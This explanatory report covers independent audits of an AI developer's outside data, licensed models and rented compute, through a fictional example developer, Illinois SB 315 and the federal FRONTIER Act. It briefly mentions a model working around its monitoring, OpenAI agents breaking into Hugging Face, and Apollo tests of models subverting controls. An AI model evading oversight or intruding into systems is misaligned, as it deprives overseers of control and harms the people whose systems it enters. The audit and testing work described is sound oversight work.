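# Independent audits of an AI developer's outside data, licensed models and contracted compute

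## What these audits cover and why suppliers matter to safety decisions

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting those weights repeatedly until the model does well on many examples. Training runs on accelerators, specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic. Developers often get part of what they need from others, for example by licensing text from publishers, training on material written by another company's model, or renting accelerators from a cloud provider. A *dependency* is data, a model or computing capacity that a developer uses but another party owns or controls.

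The terms on which a developer gets outside data, licensed models and compute can limit how it responds to a safety concern. An audit of these dependencies shows what the developer has agreed to and how much freedom it has left to act.

The worked numbers from here on are for a fictional company, the example developer. It licenses a newspaper group's archive to use as training text. It also trains on answers from another company's model, which engineers call *distillation*. It rents 100,000 accelerators for 90 days, or 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million accelerator-hours.

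These dependencies behave quite differently after signature. Once a model has trained on newspaper articles, they leave traces in its weights, and the publisher can't collect those the way a library collects a book. Access to another company's model usually runs over the internet, so its owner can switch it off in an afternoon. Accelerator time spoils: an hour that goes unused on day 40 is gone on day 41. (Had the example developer started from another company's weights and trained them further, those weights would be its *base model*, and the dependency would sit inside its own product.)

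### Audits, evaluations and inspections

An *audit* is an independent check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it more fully as verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Suppose the example developer claims it can halt a training run within a day of finding a problem. An auditor would want to see the compute contract and the log from the last time anyone halted a run, and to interview whoever has the authority to halt one.

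An *evaluation* is narrower. It tests what a model can do or how it behaves, typically by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Evaluators themselves are modest about it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure the results mean much outside the settings of the test. An audit may use evaluations as evidence, but no amount of questioning the example developer's model would reveal that its archive licence runs out in March. (Brundage and his co-authors use "evaluation" more widely, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation behind it.)

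In a regulator's *inspection*, a public authority uses legal power to demand evidence, and the company faces consequences if it refuses. Government testing is often voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both under agreements that OpenAI was free to decline. The US team found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user, and used them to build an attack that worked about half the time.

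### Five decisions that a supplier can limit

A *safety decision* is a choice to pause training, delay or withdraw a model, delete data, retrain, or give evidence to outsiders. The contract terms in the cases below are invented unless a source is cited.

The first decision is whether to pause. On day 40 of the rental, staff at the example developer notice the model working around its monitoring, and they want ten days to find out why. Leaving the chips idle for that long would waste 24 million accelerator-hours, a ninth of the rental. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer must pay for this reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it. The provider may also have promised the chips to another customer from day 91, in which case the developer can't add the lost days to the end of the rental.

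A delay can also put a model outside the terms of a licence. Suppose the newspaper group licensed its archive only for models that go on sale within a year of signing. Four more months of safety testing could then mean the developer loses the right to sell the model at all, and the managers deciding whether to extend the testing would know this.

A data licence can interfere with safety work by forbidding deletion or by requiring it. The developer may want to delete articles that taught the model something dangerous, while the licence obliges it to keep a complete copy so that the publisher can check royalties. Or the licence may oblige the developer to destroy the archive when the term ends, which would also destroy what an investigator needs to trace a later fault to its source. This duty to destroy the archive is a *continuing obligation*, a duty that still binds the developer after the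 data, model or compute has been delivered or used.

Retraining a model requires its inputs again. If the company whose model supplied the answers has since closed the example developer's account, the developer can't get new answers from it, and the old ones may no longer be lawful to use. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use during the training of GPT models, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. This Ukrainian report relies on Engadget and doesn't connect the block to any safety work, so it shows only that a rival can cut off access on its own judgement.

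Supplier contracts can also affect what evidence an auditor gets. An auditor asks the example developer for usage logs from the rented data centre, and the developer replies that its contract with the cloud provider makes those logs confidential. Without seeing the contract, the auditor can't tell whether it forbids sharing the logs or the developer just doesn't want to share them.

Contracts rarely stop a determined company. Most of these terms only make a decision more expensive, and a rich developer can pay for idle machines. But Brundage and colleagues point out that safety teams already face internal pressure to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can keep its date. A large bill for waiting adds to that pressure. Some terms can also take away what the developer needs to carry out a safety decision. If a supplier has ended access for good, or the machines have gone to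 another customer, money may not bring them back in time. An auditor should record these terms separately from those that only make a safety decision expensive.

### The January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed plan so far for auditing the leading developers. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Kahn (2026) reported the nonprofit's launch on 15 January 2026 in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. AVERI mostly wants other people to do the auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a kind of think tank and says it plans some pilot audits. Several co-authors work at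 organisations that already assess AI models or could sell audits, which is a reason to read the case for more auditing with some care, but less of a reason to doubt the descriptions of how auditing works.

Brundage and his co-authors mainly argue that an auditor should examine the whole company. They worry about "abstraction errors", where an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about one part of it. For example, a developer may run a well-guarded public chatbot alongside an internal research model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and an audit of the chatbot alone would find no problems. So they want auditors to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, meaning who decides what and how. On hardware, auditors need to know what computing power the company has access to and how it uses it. Access is a better test than ownership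 for the example developer, which owns none of its 100,000 accelerators. If a company can't account for its computing, the paper argues, it may not fully understand its activities, or it may be misleading the auditor.

The paper also argues that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. It proposes auditing upstream, at the company that made the model, which works if that company agrees. If it doesn't, the auditor of a developer with a licensed base model will be missing evidence, and the developer can't provide it.

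The proposal sorts audits by depth into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table shows the parts most relevant to dependencies. Brundage and colleagues consider the costs very uncertain, and the readiness dates are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence on training, data and compute | What the auditor still can't rule out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
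| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The company's attestations about training | Hidden training runs, or any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Compute allocation records, samples of training logs, subsets of training data, records of governance decisions | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
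| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Training data, detailed compute accounts with cryptographic proof of origin, authority to examine any decision | Tampered monitoring, collusion, compromised hardware supply chains | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of data and weights, short-notice visits to physical sites | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of yet | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

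The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It concedes that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to accept claims about compute without verifying them.

Contracts don't fit these levels very neatly. Measuring what 100,000 accelerators did for 90 days is hard and belongs towards the top of the table, but a competent lawyer can read the rental agreement in a few days, and nothing technical prevents that at AAL-1. A higher level is needed for confidence that the developer has handed over *every* agreement, including side letters. AAL-4 is also difficult to apply to a developer that rents compute, because its methods include unannounced site inspections and destructive testing of sample chips, and the example developer's cloud provider owns both the site and the chips.

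The appendix on access lists 37 kinds of information that a company might open to auditors. Several concern dependencies, including compute accounting records (such as allocation logs and a reconciliation of declared against logged computing), board minutes, decision logs, summaries of training data, and the "lineage" of models, meaning their families and saved versions. Auditors may also question external parties "to clarify the existence and extent of engagement", which is the closest item on the list to writing to a supplier.

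No entry mentions a data licence, a model licence, a compute contract or any other agreement with a supplier. A summary of training data would show an auditor roughly what the example developer trained on. It wouldn't necessarily include each dataset's *provenance*, the documented history of who made it, from what, and how it reached the developer, and it certainly wouldn't include the terms on which the developer obtained it. The paper does discuss "flow-down" agreements, which pass duties from one contract to the next, but it applies them to the specialists a lead auditor hires.

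This is probably an oversight, since Brundage and his co-authors call the list non-exhaustive and the AAL-3 authority to examine any decision would presumably extend to the contracts behind it. Still, an auditor who copied the appendix into an engagement letter would have no line that clearly covers the archive licence, so the letter should name supplier agreements explicitly.

### What published audits have examined

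A limited search to November 2026 found no published audit of a leading developer that examined its data licences, model licences and compute contracts. Unpublished audits may exist, because developers and evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts and such an audit could easily stay private.

The public record gives little reason to expect one, though. Brundage and colleagues reported that at the start of 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever saw training data and seldom had more than a few weeks. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, looked at Anthropic's methods, evaluation results, deployment information and safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September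 2026, twelve of them in partnership with the developer, and two broader risk-assessment exercises during 2026. Its proposal for future work covers internal incidents, whether a developer's AI agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Supplier terms aren't among its main subjects.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes still lacked "genuinely independent audits". Pressure grew after incidents that summer, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that, NPR reported, includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*,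 drawing on Reuters, reports that the accord lacks clear instructions for conducting the checks.

Anthropic then named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider with access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. Auditors of dependencies should be especially wary of such ties, since their own firm could be one of the developer's commercial partners.

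OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The access on offer, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff. Access to training data is a real advance on January, but the list mentions neither licences nor compute contracts. An assessor could therefore read every article in a licensed archive and still not know whether the developer is allowed to delete one. Apollo's tests don't cover suppliers either. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months, testing four claims about whether models have learned or attempted to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind such subversion.

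Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or protection of intellectual property, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Any auditor of dependencies should want the same right to explain. However, Apollo's agreement is with OpenAI and does not bind a publisher or cloud provider that has its own confidentiality clause.

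## What a private auditor can require from the developer

A private auditor sees only what the developer has agreed, or is required by statute, to show it. Regulators and courts can sometimes force a company to hand over evidence, but an auditor has no such power of its own.

In a voluntary audit, access depends on the engagement letter, the contract under which the developer hires the auditor. Suppose the example developer's letter promises "information relevant to model safety". The auditor asks for the compute contract, and the developer's lawyers object that a rental agreement is a commercial document. The auditor could sue, but few would take a paying client to court over this. It is more likely to resign, or to continue and record a *scope limitation*, which is evidence it needed but could not obtain. The auditor must then reflect that limitation in its conclusion. Naming the supplier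 agreements in the engagement letter makes such a dispute less likely.

A statute can set a minimum that the auditor can require and the developer can't bargain away. In the United States, one state has enacted such a minimum for yearly audits, and a bill in Congress would go further.

### The Illinois audit duty

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). (New York required only a single audit, when a developer first grew large enough, according to Capitol News Illinois.)

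As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. If the example developer had revenue of $600 million that year, it would meet the revenue test. Its 216 million accelerator-hours are about 7.8 × 10¹¹ seconds, so its training run would pass the compute threshold if each chip averaged 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which current chips can comfortably do.

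The count is harder for a company that starts from a licensed base model. The total includes the original training run as well as later modifications, so on a plain reading the company must add the base model's training to its own. The base model's owner may be the only one who knows the figure for the base model.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A large developer must retain an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

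The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents, require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and require confidentiality. These rules must protect the developer's trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety.

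A ban on notes makes contracts harder to review. The clause on ending a compute rental may be on page 80 of the main agreement, with the amount payable in a separate schedule and an exception in a letter signed a year later. An auditor who has to remember all of this will make mistakes, so they should at least ask to keep notes that never leave the room.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and make recommendations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to make employees and contractors follow the rules. The rest of the report mostly covers the audit itself: who worked on it, how the firm manages conflicts of interest, what methods it used and what kind of information it reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report. The developer then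 has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The Act does not require the auditor to list what it requested but did not receive. The auditor can include that list when it describes its methods, and probably should.

Its independence rule also doesn't cover financial interests in the developer's suppliers. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But an auditing firm that owned shares in the example developer's cloud provider would still meet this rule. The report would have to disclose any conflict of interest held by someone working on the audit, which would help if that person owned the shares, but it's less clear that this requirement would cover the firm's own investments.

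Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of the revenue at which the audit duty starts to apply, and $3 million for each later one. The list of violations includes failing to have an audit but doesn't separately mention refusing the auditor a document, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the document wasn't the audit the Act requires. That argument looks good if the developer withheld nearly everything, but weaker if it withheld one compute contract.

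### Whether licences and compute contracts fall inside a compliance audit

The Illinois right of access is limited to the scope of the audit, which covers the developer's compliance with one section of the Act. That section mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

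The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, the response to safety incidents, and internal governance. Training data, licences and suppliers aren't among them. An auditor who wants to read a supplier's contract therefore has to show that one of the ten topics makes it necessary. Nobody has tested such an argument yet, since the first audits are more than a year away.

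An auditor has the strongest case for seeing the compute contract. The example developer's unreleased weights are on its cloud provider's machines, and the framework must describe how the developer secures those weights against transfer by "internal or external parties". An auditor probably couldn't check this without reading the part of the contract that covers security and the provider's own access to the machines. The developer could hand over that part and withhold the payment terms.

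The auditor would need a different argument to get the payment terms. Suppose the framework commits the developer to halting training within a day if the model crosses a risk threshold. The auditor could say that it can't judge the controls behind this commitment without knowing what a halt would cost and who has authority to approve that cost. The developer could reply that a compliance audit covers what it did, and that if the model crossed no threshold this year, the cost of a halt never came up. Both positions seem reasonable, though the Act's requirement for a detailed assessment of internal controls slightly favours the auditor.

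A data licence usually has little to do with whether a developer follows its safety framework. A developer could breach every term of its licence for a newspaper archive, including the royalties, and still follow the framework fully. But if the framework relies on removing dangerous material from the training data, the auditor needs to know whether the licence lets the developer remove it. And if the developer's plan for investigating safety incidents depends on having the archive, the auditor needs to know whether the licence requires the developer to destroy it at the end of the term.

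Normally, the auditor also could not require the terms of the distillation account. But if the example developer used the other company's model to screen for dangerous requests too, that company could switch off one of the developer's safeguards. The terms on which it may do so would then be relevant to how the developer manages risk.

What the auditor can require depends largely on what the developer put in its framework. The auditor has a reason to ask about the compute contract if the developer promised to halt within a day, but very little reason if it promised only that managers will "consider appropriate action". This gives developers an unfortunate incentive to make vaguer promises in order to narrow the audit. The Act's ten topics limit how vague those promises can be, but they leave a lot of room.

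Even if the auditor wins the argument for access, a confidentiality clause in the cloud contract may stand in the way. The Illinois General Assembly barred developers from making contracts that stop their safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities, but it did not bar contracts that keep material from an auditor. However, many confidentiality clauses allow disclosures that the law requires, and a developer that owes its auditor access under the Act may be able to use that exception. The auditor should ask about it before accepting that a document is off limits.

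The cloud provider and the newspaper group have no obligations to the auditor under the Act. The Act's audit duty and its penalties for missing an audit apply to large frontier developers. A cloud provider that also trains frontier models would have to give its own auditor access to its framework, but that wouldn't help a customer's auditor.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require a yearly compliance audit, much like the Illinois one, and an assessment by an *independent verification organisation* (IVO). Under this bill, an IVO is a private body that the Commerce Department has licensed to check the largest developers. The bill's lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The table follows the bill's text dated 22 July (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

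| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development |
| Question | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and risk reduction adequate? |
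| Deadline for hiring | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later | One year after the department first licenses an IVO with capacity, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
| Frequency | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | Timely, to all materials, records, personnel, systems and other information reasonably necessary | Much the same, with unredacted material on request |
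| Limits the developer may impose | Security protocols like those in Illinois | Only reasonable ones, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Missing evidence | No specific rule | The report must describe any material limitation |
| Penalty for refusing access | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

Suppose that over three years the example developer earned $1.2 billion and spent $3 billion on AI development. It would need the compliance audit but not the IVO. Its compute rent would count towards the $3 billion, because the bill treats payments for training as development spending, so the cloud provider's invoices would help to show which duties apply.

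Both rights of access would be wider than the one in Illinois. An auditor could insist on interviewing people and looking at systems, and a refusal would clearly be a violation. Interviews could matter a good deal for supplier contracts, since the person who negotiated the compute rental may remember what the provider refused to agree to, even if no document records it.

The difference between compliance and adequacy matters even more. For the developer whose framework says that managers will consider pausing if the model behaves dangerously, a compliance auditor checks the minutes, finds that they considered it, and has little more to ask. An IVO has to judge whether a promise to consider pausing is good enough at a company that must pay for its accelerators whether or not it pauses, and will lose them on day 91. It could hardly judge that without seeing the compute contract. Data licences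 would remain a harder case, though an IVO might need them to judge whether the developer could retrain a model that turned out to be unsafe.

An IVO would send its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion on whether that was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to file its own account with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion.

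If new information led an IVO to conclude mid-cycle that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to submit a supplemental report. A supplier's actions could trigger this. If the IVO had approved the example developer's safeguards on the assumption that the developer could extend its rental, and the provider then sold the capacity to someone else, the IVO might have to withdraw its approval.

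Under the bill, an IVO *may* also refer any violation of the assessment rules to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have opted in. It *must* refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. A missing compute contract would be a matter for the attorneys general and would be unlikely to require a 72-hour referral.

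Under the heading "Pass-through of obligations", the bill makes an IVO's subcontractors, such as a specialist firm that it hires to test cybersecurity, meet the same duties as the IVO. The provision doesn't cover the developer's suppliers, such as its cloud provider and publishers.

As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), records only its introduction and its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* relays a Politico report that Trahan has been reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell &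 Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The rewriting of the bill also affects Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill as introduced would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party auditing, while under Trahan's summary of 19 November, more protective state laws would stand. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued for a harmonised national approach at a panel that Keith covers in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far in a statement that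 Capitol Releases carries. However, it wants state laws to stay in force until federal replacements are ready and some of the auditing provisions to be clarified. For now, an auditor with a large client should plan for Illinois's requirements in 2028.

### California's rules for auditors

California's SB 813, AB 1405 and Executive Order N-9-26 regulate auditors, but none of them requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies to check developers that volunteered. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct.

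Rules like these could make auditors better and easier to trust. They could also matter if a developer claimed that an auditor was unqualified to see its secrets. But state approval wouldn't entitle an auditor to read the example developer's archive licence. The auditor would still need a right of access under the engagement letter or another law.

### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

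The voluntary White House Accord covers audits, internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). President Trump has encouraged what AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) calls "self-policing" in the industry, but the White House has also considered giving the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

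The signatories have since agreed to some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these milestones, none of which covers what the auditor may see. The controls it describes concern the models' behaviour, such as whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

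Two of the signatories are also important suppliers. Nvidia sells the accelerators that many developers use, and Google rents out computing capacity. None of the reported milestones involves either company helping a customer's auditor.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by pledging to host embedded evaluators. An evaluator with access like an employee's could learn things about suppliers that a visiting auditor would miss. At the example developer, the evaluator might be in the building on day 40 when managers argue about whether ten idle days are worth paying for.

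An agreement that gives an evaluator the same access as an employee may not cover compute contracts, which most employees at an AI developer never see. A research engineer, for example, knows how many accelerators are free but not what the company owes if it stops using them. The agreement should say whether the evaluator can see what the finance and legal departments see. If the developer ends or narrows the agreement, the evaluator has only the remedies the contract provides and none under statute.

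### Reaching suppliers through contracts

None of these arrangements binds suppliers, so an auditor who needs evidence from a supplier must get it through the developer's contract with that supplier or ask the supplier to provide it voluntarily.

An *audit-rights clause* is a contract term that lets a customer, or an auditor it appoints, inspect a supplier's records or premises. Its usefulness depends on the details. Suppose the example developer's compute contract allows one inspection a year of the provider's "security controls", on 30 days' notice, by an auditor the provider has approved. The auditor could check who can enter the building where the weights are. It couldn't demand the records of how the developer used the accelerators on day 40, and if notice were given that day, the inspection couldn't start until day 70.

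The inspection clause belongs to the developer, so the auditor can normally use it only if the developer appoints the auditor and asks for the inspection. A data licence often gives the inspection right to the licensor instead. The newspaper group may have the right to send someone to check the example developer's royalty figures, while the developer has no right to check whether the group owned all the articles it licensed.

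The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is a useful precedent. Under Article 28, a company that has a cloud provider process personal data for it must have a contract that lets the company, or an auditor it appoints, inspect the provider's compliance. A developer with European users may therefore already have an audit-rights clause in its cloud contract, though the right covers only data protection. Large cloud providers also prefer to hand over a report by their own auditor rather than allow an inspection, and the developer's auditor should read closely what that report tested.

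Suppliers have suppliers too. The example developer's cloud provider may rent part of its data centre from a property company, and the newspaper group may have bought articles from a news agency. A *flow-down clause* obliges a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. With one in place, the cloud provider would have to get the property company to accept the same inspections that it accepted itself. (Article 28 requires this as well, for anyone the provider brings in to handle the personal data.)

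A flow-down clause, which requires a cloud provider to obtain the same audit rights from its own suppliers, is easy to write but hard to check. The provider may have signed its lease years earlier, and the landlord may see no reason to reopen it. The developer would then have a claim against the provider for breach, but the auditor still couldn't enter the building. Before relying on the clause, an auditor should ask to see the provider's contract with the supplier, or at least the relevant page.

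Getting either kind of clause also depends on the developer's bargaining power at signing. A customer renting 100,000 accelerators can probably get them, but a start-up that accepts a provider's standard terms online will probably have to wait for renewal or do without.

An *external confirmation* is a written answer that a supplier sends directly to the auditor. Getting one requires no inspection right. Financial auditors use confirmations routinely, for example to ask a bank how much money a client has, and International Standard on Auditing 505 sets out how. The auditor decides what to ask and whom to ask, and sends the request itself, because a developer that handled the letters could choose which ones to send or alter the answers.

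At the example developer, the auditor might ask the cloud provider to list every agreement in force with the developer, including side letters. The list would help the auditor check whether the developer has handed over all of them, which reading the documents alone cannot establish. The auditor could also ask how many accelerator-hours the provider delivered, and whether it has promised the machines to someone else from day 91. The newspaper group could confirm which version of the licence applies and whether it has waived any duty to delete.

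A letter that leaves the figure blank for the supplier to fill in is better than one that asks the supplier to confirm a figure. A busy account manager may sign a letter confirming 216 million hours without checking it. If the supplier has to provide the number, somebody has to look it up, but fewer suppliers may reply because of the extra work.

Suppliers usually don't have to answer the auditor, and a failure to answer doesn't prove anything. The developer can also refuse to let the auditor write to them. When a client does this in a financial audit, ISA 505 requires the auditor to ask why, look for evidence on whether the reason is valid and reasonable, and consider what the refusal means for the risk of fraud. An AI auditor could sensibly do the same. The Illinois right to "materials" doesn't obviously include permission to write to third parties, so the engagement letter should include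 that permission, along with the developer's written request that suppliers cooperate.

A supplier's confirmation is also less independent if the supplier owns part of the developer, because it then has its own reasons to want a good report. Several large cloud providers own stakes in AI developers that rent from them. From 2027, a large, privately held developer in Illinois must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it in a disclosure statement to the state. The auditor can ask for a copy and check whether it names any suppliers.

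### Objections about confidentiality

Developers and suppliers have reasons to keep these documents private. A compute contract shows how much capacity a developer will have and when, so a competitor who saw it could estimate the size and launch date of the developer's next model. OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research let OpenAI withhold information to protect intellectual property, which suggests that developers take this concern seriously even with assessors they chose themselves.

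The usual reply is that an auditor can read a document without taking it away. Under the security rules that Illinois permits, the example developer could show the auditor its compute contract in a locked room and keep every copy. Reading a contract is also much less risky than some other kinds of access, because the auditor doesn't need to handle the model weights or connect anything to the developer's network.

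Suppliers worry more about price. If the cloud provider gave the example developer a discount, the provider's other customers would like to know, and the auditing firm may well work for several of them. The developer could black out the price and leave visible the terms on minimum payment, ending the contract and carrying over unused hours. But the auditor needs the price to judge whether the developer can afford to pause. As a compromise, the auditor could see the price but publish only a comparison, for instance that ten idle days would cost more than the developer's annual safety budget. The auditing firm should also keep the people who saw the price away from its work for the provider's other customers.

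Another fear is that secrets given to an auditor will reach the government and then the press. In Illinois, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers are exempt from public-records requests if the state obtains them, and the federal bill has a similar exemption for IVO reports and supporting material. Suppliers have less protection in published reports. The redaction rule in the Illinois General Assembly's text protects the developer's trade secrets, so a cloud provider that wanted its own secrets removed would need another ground, such as trade secret law. The federal bill's rule for IVO reports covers trade secrets without specifying whose.

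A developer can also use confidentiality as an excuse. When the example developer says its cloud contract forbids disclosure, the auditor can ask to see just the confidentiality clause, which rarely contains anything sensitive. Many such clauses let a company show the contract to its auditors or professional advisers if they accept the same duty of secrecy. If this one doesn't, the developer can ask the cloud provider for consent, and the auditor can ask to see the provider's reply.

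## Listing the outside data, models and compute

An auditor with a right to see supplier agreements still has to find out which agreements exist. A *dependency register* is a table of all the outside data, models and compute the developer depends on. The developer may already have parts of one, such as the legal department's list of contracts and the engineers' list of datasets, and the auditor can start by combining these.

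Here is a register for the example developer's three main dependencies. The terms are fictional.

| Field | Newspaper archive | Answers from another company's model | Rented accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Newspaper group | The model's owner | Cloud provider |
| Asset | Articles used as training text | Two million written answers | 100,000 accelerators |
| Version | Copy delivered on 12 January | Version of the model that wrote them | Chip type and data centre |
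| Governing contract | Licence and one side letter | Online terms, as changed twice since | Rental agreement, payment schedule, later letter |
| End date | March | None; the owner can close the account at any time | Day 90 |
| Permitted uses | Training models that go on sale within a year of signing | Training, while the account is open | Training and testing; no reselling of idle hours |
| Continuing obligations | Destroy the archive when the licence ends | Unknown | Keep usage logs confidential |
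| Substitute available | Other archives, after months of negotiation | Another company's model, but with different answers | None of this size before day 90 |
| Safety decisions affected | Delaying, deleting, retraining | Retraining | Pausing, giving evidence |

Each row should cover one version of one asset. If the newspaper group sends a corrected archive in June, with some articles removed, that copy needs its own row, because the developer may have trained on the January copy. The contract field should list every document that changes the terms. The row may also need the developer's deadline for asking to renew, beside the end date.

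"Unknown" is better than a blank, which could mean either that there is no duty or that nobody looked.

The last two fields need judgement. Staff may write "yes" under substitutes because another supplier exists, so the auditor should ask how long a switch would take and whether anyone has tried it. The auditor should fill in the final field personally, by asking how the contract would affect each of the five safety decisions.

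### What an AI bill of materials can record

Software companies often list a program's components in a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), an inventory that other software can read. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that these inventories should cover AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has since agreed on voluntary minimum contents for an AI version. These include each model's licence and its lineage, meaning any earlier model it was fine-tuned or distilled from. The example developer's inventory would therefore name the model that wrote its two million answers.

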